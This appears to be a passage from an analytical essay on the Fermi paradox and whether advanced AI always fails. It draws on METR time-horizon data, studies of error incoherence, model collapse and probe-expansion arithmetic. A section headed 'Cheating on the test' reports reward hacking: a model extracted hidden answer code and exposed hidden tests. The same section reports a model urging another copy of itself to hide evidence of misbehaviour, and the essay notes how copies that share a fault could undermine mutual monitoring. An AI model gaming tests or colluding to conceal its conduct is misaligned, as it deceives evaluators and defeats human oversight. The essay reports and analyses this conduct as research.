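An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is the length at which the formula gives 0.8:

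t = T × (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) ≈ 0.32 T

Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole. That would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

METR estimated the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file for this model and five others. The third column shows the results of applying Ord's formula to those values.

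| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's formula | 80% horizon in METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

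The Mythos Preview result alone can't refute the formula, because METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. But all six models have shorter 80% horizons than the formula predicts. These aren't six independent tests, since the models attempted the same tasks, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

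Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall timescale, and k describes how the risk that an agent still working will fail in the next minute changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a k of about 0.66. More capable models failed less often overall, but their k was no lower. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the risk falls as agents work.

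That conclusion may have been premature, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It succeeds on about 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks, whereas with a single constant failure rate its success would drop from 47% to 22%. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task. METR found such differences among real tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

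Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't show whether an agent's risk of failure is constant or rises during a task, but that repeated runs might. If the risk is constant, two one-hour runs are together exactly as risky as one two-hour run. If it rises, the two short runs are safer, because the second hour of a task is riskier than the first. So an agent seems to face a rising risk if it completes both of two one-hour tasks more often than it completes one two-hour task.

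Zhao could reject a constant or falling risk of failure for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, Zhao could do so for three of the five strong models that allowed a comparison between separate batches of runs, but for none when counting only tasks that humans had timed. No model in either set clearly showed a falling risk. All of this assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, but the data can't rule out that they are harder from the first minute.

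### Why the horizons can't be stretched to millions of years

It is tempting to ask how long a machine with a horizon of 17 hours would last if it ran a planet. A million years is about 500 million times that horizon. Three curves give these chances of success on a task of that length:

- Ord's constant rate gives about 1 in 10^150,000,000.
- Hamilton's curve gives about 1 in 10^157,000.
- The type of curve that METR uses gives about 1 in 10 million.

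The last two curves both pass exactly through the two measured figures for Mythos Preview. But if 100 million civilisations had each built such a machine, as Garrett's figures would allow, one curve would predict no survivors and the other about ten. Ord notes that even at a 99% success rate, the two types of curve give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20, and the data don't favour either type.

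Only 5 of the 228 tasks behind these figures take humans 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent fails a task when its work doesn't pass a test, and the same agent could then try again. A machine in charge of a civilisation would fail at many tasks without halting, and what matters for the Fermi paradox is whether it could recover from those failures.

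### More capable and more reliable

AI agents have become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length as they have become more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, meaning it had a 50% chance of completing a task of that length. The curves for Mythos Preview, released about fourteen months later, imply roughly a 90% chance on a one-hour task. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

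The trend in time horizons may overstate AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data on real work at OpenAI, where horizons at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. The horizons still grew, however, and shrinking horizons would support the hypothesis more strongly.

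### Random and systematic errors

Reliability is only part of the question, because two machines that fail equally often can fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI errors look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents. They split the error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. If the right answer is A, a model that answers B every time has only bias, while one that answers B, then D, then C has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

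The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky behaviour, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times, unless the experiment required a different number.

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. That might only mean that hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

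The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, models of various sizes learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

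A model can be more incoherent than another and still be more stable overall. In a made-up example, a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large model has 0.05 of each. Incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance, is 25% for the small model and 50% for the large one. Yet the large model's answers vary less, and its total error is a quarter of the small model's.

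These results fit Raiden's picture of a powerful but erratic AI better than they fit Bailey's competent rival species. However, random errors are less promising for the machine failure hypothesis than systematic ones, because a machine can average them away. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from the same model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias didn't change. Similarly, backups protect against independent failures but not against a flaw they all share. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is of limited use to a machine that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

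The study's tasks also had clear right answers, so it provides little evidence about machines whose makers gave them the wrong objective. Hägele and colleagues expect that kind of systematic error to dominate in very capable models if training doesn't remove it. A very capable machine that consistently pursued the wrong objective might try to take over.

### Losing the thread

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each decision was easy, but performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. This suggests that skill at individual steps doesn't guarantee stability over long periods, which is roughly what a machine would need to run a civilisation.

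That result also dates from February 2025, before the large rise in horizons. Later tests are longer and more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. It also explains that running a business is a hard test of steadiness because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. The final balance shows how well an agent did but little about why, so newer tests also record performance along the way. None of these simulations lets the agent alter its own design, and an agent that does badly ends with a low balance but is not destroyed.

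### Training on their own output

Around 2024, some researchers worried that AI would suffer model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes as the gradual decline of models when each generation trains on the output of the one before. The main cause is a steady loss of information about the real data. Suppose that one sentence in a hundred in the original text is about beekeeping, and that each new model learns from 100 sentences written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 sentences is about beekeeping (0.99¹⁰⁰). If so, the next model learns nothing about beekeeping, and neither do the models trained after it.

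Model collapse is the closest thing in current AI to Raiden's machine that gets worse with every modification. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found a simple remedy, which is to train each generation on the original data as well as the new output. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much artificial data can still leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. Even so, the decline levels off. A machine that redesigned itself could protect its knowledge in the same way, by keeping the original data, but this wouldn't protect it from a bad change to its goals or to the code that checks its work.

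### Cheating on the test

Training that rewards success can also teach a model to earn the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. It resembles wireheading but is milder, because the agent exploits the scoring without necessarily taking control of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests.

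The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards the attempts, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. One model is too little evidence to show that cheating increases with ability, and METR thinks the wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat. But the machine kept working despite the fault, as Eurisko did with its parasitic rule. The AI agents involved in the 2026 hacking incidents also failed in ways that affected outside systems, rather than by halting.

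METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so easy to see. It would worry more if later models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had also reported cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This weakens one of the safeguards Finnveden and colleagues proposed, in which several copies check one another, because copies that share a fault may also help to hide it.

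### Machines that repair machines

AI systems can also find ways to correct faults in other AI systems. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reported an experiment in which AI agents proposed training methods and data to correct another model's behaviour. The agents addressed ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to prompts that get round a model's restrictions. The best methods greatly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's abilities. These methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

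Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same tests. Their methods did worse than the best automated ones, and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the humans had to submit a method in a single attempt and were compared with the agents' best results.

Premise 3 of the hypothesis, that nearly all advanced AI fails, is harder to defend if machines can repair one another. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the work of making AI safe has no such measure, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor machines notice. People would then trust a system that they should not. The hypothesis requires hidden faults of this kind, but the argument shows only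 that they could happen.

### What a short record can tell us about self-redesign

Anthropic's own development work is probably the nearest thing to AI redesigning itself. METR spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and reported in November that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a year of heavy AI involvement in building AI made the resulting models better at tasks that are easy to check. This counts against the idea that machines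 decay as soon as they help to design their successors.

Experience with existing AI systems is very weak evidence about small risks. If every major change to a system carried a 0.1% risk of disaster, developers would have to make about 3,000 changes before the chance of having had no disaster fell to 5%. Yet that risk, if it stayed constant, would destroy almost every machine that rewrote itself daily for fifty years. A few years of experience can therefore rule out only immediate failure, and machines might still break after decades.

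The stability record of existing AI systems also reflects the work of their engineers. When a new version performs badly, its developers discard it and go back to the old one, so the public sees only the versions they kept. No existing system has had to find and reverse its own bad changes over a long period.

In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the machines' designs useful. A machine that rewrote itself without human help would depend on such evaluations. If it became much better at changing its code than at judging the changes, the risk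 from each rewrite could rise as it grew more capable. But its judgement might catch up, and a cautious machine could put off rewriting itself until then.

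## Whether every civilisation could fail in the same way

A fault that stops 99.9% of advanced machines cannot explain the silence if civilisations are common, because a single exception could fill the Galaxy. Hart used this argument against nuclear war, and it is also the main objection to machine failure. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, rejects global warming and nuclear war for the same reason. He accepts that a hostile AI could in theory be thorough enough, but finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would fall to one.

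### How rare the exceptions would have to be

Garrett's optimistic factors imply one new civilisation a century, or about 100 million over the life of our Galaxy. When the pass probability p is small, the chance that none of N independent civilisations spreads simplifies to

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The chance of silence is 50% when pN is about 0.69. For silence to be at least that likely with 100 million civilisations, p can be at most about 7 in a billion, roughly the chance of tossing 27 heads in a row. In his exchange with Raiden, Turchin imagined 100,000 AIs in the part of the universe whose light has reached us, which would raise the limit to about 7 in a million.

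| Number of civilisations | Pass probability that gives silence an even chance | Chance of silence if the pass probability is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 7 in a million | 90% |
| 100 million | 7 in a billion | about 1 in 10⁴³ |

The hypothesis looks much more plausible if there were only 100 civilisations, but machine failure would then explain very little, because rarity would already have cut the number of civilisations by a factor of a million, leaving only 100 for machine failure to stop.

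Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, knows of no single hazard that would kill with nearly 100% efficiency on almost every habitable planet. He proposes instead that species face a long series of different threats, and that the share surviving n of them falls as a power of n, as in Lotka's law for the number of scientists who publish n papers. With Lotka's figures, the share would be about 0.6/n². This falls too slowly to help explain the paradox, because each new threat is less dangerous to the survivors than the one before. A species would have to face about 9,300 threats before its chance of survival dropped to 7 in a billion. If the threats were independent and each killed half of all species, 28 would be enough.

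### How little effort expansion takes

The objection assumes that a civilisation that avoided the failure could fill the Galaxy fairly easily. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilisation could even send probes to every galaxy within reach.

Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn the material into solar collectors and put them into orbit around the Sun. Each batch takes five years, and its power speeds up the mining for the next. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass removed in the last four. The collectors then power fixed launchers, so the probes need rockets only for braking.

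In one version, each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, the part that lands and copies itself. The whole probe weighs 15 tonnes, including the nuclear fusion fuel it needs to brake from 80% of the speed of light. Sending two probes to each of about 760 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. If collectors capture a third of the Sun's output and the launchers waste half of that, collecting enough energy for all the launches takes six hours.

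The figure of 30 grams is speculative, and is based on the fact that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne replicator, the mass of a cautious design from 1980. The launches would then take 11,400 years, still very short compared with the age of the Galaxy. They regard their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest, but both matter much less for a probe that crosses our own Galaxy at 1% of light speed.

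A defender of the machine failure explanation would dispute a different assumption, that machines can eventually do any task people can. If advanced machines always break down, they might never finish the work on Mercury. However, most of that work is repetitive mining and manufacturing, which may not need the kind of mind that breaks down.

The calculation can also be run in reverse to find the pass probability that would give an even chance of silence. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. If civilisations had arisen in each of those galaxies at Garrett's rate for the 8 billion years before then, N would be about 2 × 10¹⁴, and the pass probability would have to be about 3 in 10¹⁵.

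A group could start an expansion even if the rest of its civilisation did not want one. Armstrong and Sandberg list space enthusiasts, religious groups and people escaping from a dominant power as possible founders. To prevent this, extinction would have to happen before the first probes leave, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the gap between acquiring dangerous technologies and finishing the launches could be as short as a few decades. Some civilisations might also settle their own planetary system before developing such technologies.

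### Independent and shared failure

These calculations assume that each civilisation survives or fails independently of the others. But if something common to all civilisations makes failure certain, a hundred million of them will produce no more survivors than one.

Suppose there is a chance q that failure is a law for every civilisation of our kind. If there is no such law, each civilisation passes independently with probability p. Then

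chance of silence = q + (1 − q) × e^(−pN)

However many civilisations there are, the chance of silence can never be less than q, the chance of a law that makes every civilisation fail. With p at one in a million and 100 million civilisations, the chance of silence without such a law is about 1 in 10⁴³. A 1% chance of a law raises it to 1%. The number of civilisations then hardly matters, and the dispute is about the size of q.

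If we were certain that civilisations were common, we would have to treat the silence as overwhelming evidence for a law that they all fail in the same way, even if that law had seemed unlikely at first. With less certainty, we could explain the silence without such a law by concluding that civilisations are rare.

The law would also have to hold almost without exception. If one civilisation in a million escaped it, 100 million civilisations would include 100 exceptions.

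Uncertainty about p has a similar effect, because a wrong estimate of p is wrong for every civilisation at once. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of silence is about one in 100 million. If every power of ten between 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ is equally likely, the chance is about 18%, and if the range extends to 10⁻²⁰, it is 59%. Someone who takes extremely small values of p seriously will not find the silence surprising. But to justify taking them seriously, we again need to find something that could make failure nearly universal.

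### What could make failure a law

Mathematics is the same for every species, so a theorem that all sufficiently advanced machines stop would apply everywhere, but nobody has proved such a theorem. The theorems of Turing and Löb limit what a machine can prove about programs, including itself, but a machine can keep working despite those limits.

Raiden suggested that unstable AIs of different designs might drift towards similar behaviour as they modified themselves, much as balls released at different points in a bowl all roll to the bottom. If that behaviour never included launching a probe, they would all fail in the same way. But Raiden gave no example of such behaviour and no reason why it would exclude probes.

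Competition could also push different civilisations into the same mistake. Garrett notes that governments have an incentive to adopt AI before making it safe, because it can give their country an advantage over its rivals, and that some would be tempted to break any rules they had agreed. Rivalry may be common among intelligent species, since evolution involves competition. But its intensity presumably varies, and some planets may have only one government. Even if 99.9% of 100 million civilisations rushed into a fatal design, 100,000 would not.

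*New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future of Humanity*, a 2020 blog post about a lecture by the economist James Miller, proposes a more general cause. An AI could be much smarter than its makers without being omniscient, so the effects of its actions might outgrow its ability to predict them. The post compares this with disasters that living things have brought on themselves, such as the Oxygen Catastrophe, when microbes filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time. The comparison makes it plausible that powerful machines would often cause disasters, but some life, including our ancestors, survived every one of the Earth's disasters.

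#### A trap that nobody fears

Miller doubted that AI was the filter. In the comments on Raiden's post, he argued that many humans fear AI, so other intelligent species might fear it too and decide not to build it. He thought a better candidate would be something that most industrial species do and none fears. As an example, he imagined a quirk of physics that makes a species' first radio destroy its planet. The species could discover the danger only by solving string theory, long after it would have built a radio.

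Such a trap could be nearly universal because it would catch cautious and reckless species alike. AI fits this role less well because weaker systems fail visibly first. But such a warning isn't always enough, since humans fear AI and are building it anyway. The flawed proof of safety that Raiden imagined could also overcome a civilisation's fears. For such proofs to explain the silence, almost every civilisation would have to trust one, and the flaws would all have to be fatal.

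Turchin thought that many dangers together could have the same effect as one hidden trap. He counted about 100 possible causes of human extinction and argued that they would arrive together and interact. For example, a civilisation might need safe AI quickly to prevent disasters with biotechnology, but also need as much time as possible to make the AI safe. Miller answered that this might account for fewer than 100 lost civilisations, but that his hidden trap was the better explanation if there had been more than about 10,000. A trap that gives no warning can catch any number of civilisations. A difficult set of problems leaves each civilisation some chance of solving them, so, as in the formula for silence, the more civilisations there are, the more likely it is that at least one survives.

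### Turchin and Raiden on the ways out

Even if a law made every advanced AI fail, civilisations could still spread in three ways: their probes could outlast the AI, survivors could rebuild, or they could expand without advanced AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that all advanced AI fails, and that if it does, each of these routes has a 20% chance of being impossible for every civilisation. If these chances are independent, q is only 0.1 × 0.2³, or 0.08%.

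#### Probes launched before the crash

Turchin opened the exchange with his point about simple self-replicating probes, which an AI could launch before it crashed.

Raiden replied that most AIs might not bother with such probes, because an AI with reason to expand could lead the expansion itself. But an AI that planned to expand might well send some ahead as scouts or as a precaution.

His suggestion that an unstable AI would destroy itself before it could build a probe is more plausible, because damaging a planet is easier than building a machine that can cross interstellar space and reproduce. But to explain the paradox, the AI would have to destroy itself quickly in nearly every case.

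Raiden also thought a working probe would be intelligent enough to fail like its parent, but a probe probably needs less intelligence than that. Bacteria and acorns copy themselves without any, although they do so on a planet that suits them. The 500-tonne probe designed in 1980 needed only basic AI, and would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it gathered fuel slowly.

Peacock supports Raiden from another direction. He expects probes to face so many hazards that they might find it almost as hard to spread as a biological species would. But an expanding line of probes can survive a high failure rate. Suppose each working probe makes two copies, and each copy has a 60% chance of reaching another star and making two more. If x is the chance that the whole line eventually dies out, then

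x = (0.4 + 0.6x)²

because each copy either fails or starts a line that dies out later. The solution is x = 4/9, so a line that starts with one working probe has a 56% chance of continuing indefinitely, even though 40% of the copies fail. If ten probes each start a line, all ten die out in only about three cases in 10,000. As with backups, a flaw in the shared design could still stop every probe.

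#### Whether there can be no exceptions at all

Turchin then argued that a solution to the Fermi paradox must work in every case. He found it implausible that 100,000 AIs would all fall into the same trap before launching a probe. Raiden answered that the trap only had to catch enough of them that our observations would not be incredibly unlikely, and that he would not be very surprised if none of the 100,000 had succeeded.

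Raiden is right about what the hypothesis has to show, since a low pass probability, p, can produce silence without a law that every AI fails. But with 100,000 AIs, p still has to be around 7 in a million for a 50% chance of silence, and at 46 in a million the chance falls to 1%. He gave two further reasons why p might be so low. A probe would have to escape before the AI's self-destruction reached it, and an insane AI would be unlikely to design a sane probe.

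A probe might escape quickly. At 1% of the speed of light, it would pass the distance of Neptune in about 17 days, although a slower one might need years. Escape would be difficult only if the AI destroyed itself very soon after the launch, or if the destruction extended far beyond its home planet.

An AI's madness could spoil its later designs, but the AI might have designed the probe while it was still working well, or copied a design its makers had left. A probe with a simple fixed program also would not inherit complicated values from the AI.

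#### Survivors who rebuild

Turchin then argued that if the AI halted and its makers survived, they could return to "old school" space travel, with crews flying their own ships. Raiden first thought he meant intelligent beings that the AI had created, and did not reply after Turchin explained that he meant the AI's original makers.

Survivors would also know what had happened. This is a serious problem for Miller's kind of trap, because a civilisation that remembers a danger can't be taken by surprise by it again. After the crash, people could build simpler machines, keep them separate from essential services or refuse to build them. For the same civilisation to keep failing this way, each crash would have to erase all memory of its cause, or the survivors would have to repeat the mistake knowingly.

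Survivors might have a very long time to try again. *Two Types of Future Filters*, a blog post by Robin Hanson, estimates that the Earth can support life for another 1.5 billion years. If each recovery took 12,000 years, like humanity's path from farming to spaceflight, that would allow up to 125,000 attempts, though a species could die out or run short of some essential resource long before then. If 100 million civilisations each made that many attempts, the chance of success per attempt would have to be about 6 in 10¹⁴ for there to be an even chance that all of them failed.

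Hanson argues that even a disaster that kills every human would probably only delay expansion. Big brains could evolve again from the surviving animals, and there might be enough time for this even if most multicellular life were lost. A failure counts as a filter only if a planet has just one chance to produce a civilisation that expands, or if every civilisation that arises there fails.

A replacement species would weaken the machine-failure hypothesis less than surviving makers who remembered the crash would. It would probably know nothing about the first crash and could repeat it. If each planet produced two or three intelligent species instead of one, N would only double or triple.

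### Civilisations that refuse to build AI

Miller raised another difficulty for Turchin's idea that a civilisation faces too many dangers at once. He imagined a planet whose king resembles Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, but lives for 1,000 Earth years and can block research into any technology. Turchin replied that the dangers might be too complex to prevent even by banning most technologies. But he admitted that his idea had a weak point, because something would have to stop every civilisation from making even one self-replicating probe.

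Banning AI might itself be fatal. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that AI may be the only way to control the risks of synthetic biology and other dangerous technologies. If so, a civilisation that refused AI would die of something else. Explaining the silence would then require two filters, one for civilisations that build AI and another, just as effective, for those that don't.

The ban would explain the silence only if it also kept people at home. Hanson describes a world government that could forbid interstellar travel, or the technology needed for it, because it fears settlers would escape its control and eventually become more powerful than it. But he finds it hard to imagine this prohibition lasting as long as the civilisation. If it ended even briefly, a few ships might leave.

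A civilisation might also reject superintelligence but keep simpler automation, which could be enough for a slow probe. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-replicating probe. They don't recommend it, because it would weigh thousands of tonnes and have serious social problems, but it wouldn't require advanced AI.

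We have no evidence of how many civilisations would refuse to build advanced AI. Suppose only one in 1,000 refused, and only one in 1,000 of those ever sent out settlers who succeeded. Among 100 million civilisations, that would still leave 100 exceptions. Even if advanced AI always made civilisations fail, that wouldn't rule out these 100, because they don't have it.

### Escaping a shared fate by acting at random

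If every earlier civilisation fell into the same trap, a civilisation that reasoned as they did would fall into it too. Carl Shulman's *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) compares this with Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo but meets Death there, because Death correctly predicts whatever he decides.

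Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that a civilisation could escape by tossing a coin. If the man chose between the two cities this way and Death couldn't predict the coin, the man would have a 50% chance of surviving. For a civilisation, the coin might decide which technologies to abandon, what kind of government to have or how fast to develop.

They work through an example with 100 earlier civilisations that all perished. If random choices had saved one in ten, we would expect about ten survivors, so the strategy's chance of success must be lower and can be only about one in 100. Seven coin tosses give 128 combinations of choices, and if just one of them is safe, a civilisation has a 1 in 128 chance of finding it. Even if all 100 civilisations had tried this, there would be a 46% chance that none had survived. With 100 million predecessors, a civilisation would need about 27 tosses, and its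 chance of survival would be about 1 in 134 million.

Choosing a strategy at random could also destroy civilisations that would have survived by following the most sensible one. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomise at all, so that about half of civilisations would keep to the plan that seemed best.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of their proposal, Vladimir Slepnev compared the problem to an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner has in mind. A student who knows that someone equally clever has already failed should avoid the obvious answer, "apple", and try the next most obvious. Turchin replied that civilisations don't know how many others came before them. If they all assume that 100 did, they will all choose the 101st most obvious strategy and fail. Slepnev came to agree that students who don't know how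 many others came before them should choose at random.

A civilisation might do better by using information that earlier ones lacked. Turchin suggested choosing a strategy according to the age of the universe, so that civilisations that arose at different times would choose differently. Miller and Felton, whom Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, recommend looking for clues in astronomical facts that nobody could have observed earlier. They also warn against relying on cheap and obvious safety measures, since those are the ones earlier civilisations are most likely to have tried.

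Randomising would also require everyone to obey the result. If countries kept making their own choices, one of them would probably develop the fatal technology anyway. Turchin and Yampolskiy discuss giving up nanotechnology, synthetic biology or high-energy physics, but treat AI separately, partly because safe AI could reduce the other risks and partly because they doubt AI is the filter.

Deliberately choosing at random may add little to the variety that already exists among civilisations. A hundred million species with different bodies, histories and governments would have made very different choices anyway. If none of those choices saved anyone, the cause of failure probably doesn't depend on the kinds of choices that vary, so choosing at random wouldn't help us avoid it.

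## The rival explanation that life or intelligence is rare

The silence may simply mean that hardly any planet ever produces a civilisation. The difficulty could lie at any of three stages.

Life may rarely start. If the first living thing needed a particular combination of parts, the chance of it forming fell steeply with each extra part. Fifty parts that can each take two forms have about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. Nobody knows how many parts had to be right, or how much chemistry narrowed the possibilities, so the probability is uncertain by dozens of powers of ten.

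Complex life may seldom evolve from simple life. The complex cells that make up animals and plants probably arose when one microbe began living inside another, more than a billion years after life began. The best-known version of the claim that complex life is rare is the Rare Earth argument, which the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee set out in a 2000 book. They argued that planets like ours are very rare, and that anything like an animal is unlikely to evolve even on those planets.

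Technological intelligence may rarely evolve, even where there is complex life. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) recount a debate between the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr noted that only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved such intelligence. Sagan replied that even if each route to intelligence is unlikely, one may well succeed if there are enough of them. Mayr's count is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any species able to make such a count is probably the first on its planet to evolve technological intelligence, and so would find only itself.

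### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

People who find the silence puzzling usually put a best guess into each factor of the Drake equation and multiply. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this method creates the puzzle by treating very uncertain numbers as known.

Suppose that the Galaxy has a million suitable planets, and that a planet must pass three steps to produce a civilisation. Each step is either easy, with a 1 in 10 chance of success, or hard, with a 1 in 10,000 chance. We don't know which, and think both equally likely.

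| Number of hard steps | Probability | Expected civilisations | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 1,000 | almost zero |
| 1 | 37.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.000001 | almost 100% |

The average number of civilisations is about 125, and nearly all of that average comes from the top row. But the most likely number is zero, with a probability of about 64%. Someone who multiplied best guesses, using the average chance of about 5% for each step, would also get 125 civilisations. If they treated that 5% as certain, they would put the chance of an empty Galaxy at about 1 in 10⁵⁴ and conclude that they faced a paradox.

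Sandberg and colleagues give a similar example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the averages gives 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, but the galaxy still has about a 21% chance of being empty.

They then applied the method to the real Drake equation in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random many thousands of times. Then they chose their own ranges, letting the star formation rate vary from 1 to 100 stars a year, the fraction of planets with life that also have intelligence from 0.001 to 1, and the lifetime of a civilisation from 100 to 10 billion years, with every power of ten equally likely. For the origin of life they used a far wider range, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten around a generous central estimate of one origin per suitable planet.

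With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The table shows the probability that we are alone, first under each method and then after Sandberg and colleagues updated their own figures to account for three kinds of silence.

| Basis | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
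| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| …and 1,000 stars show no civilisation | 53% | 39% |
| …and no surveyed galaxy has a Type III civilisation | 66% | 54% |
| …and nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row is the most striking, but it can't be used against machine failure, because its calculation assumes that every civilisation spreads, which the machine failure hypothesis denies. The second row doesn't have this problem. Its result depends almost entirely on the origin of life. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chances of being alone are still 41% and 32%. This result therefore depends on whether life could be that hard to start.

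### Why hard steps predict a late arrival

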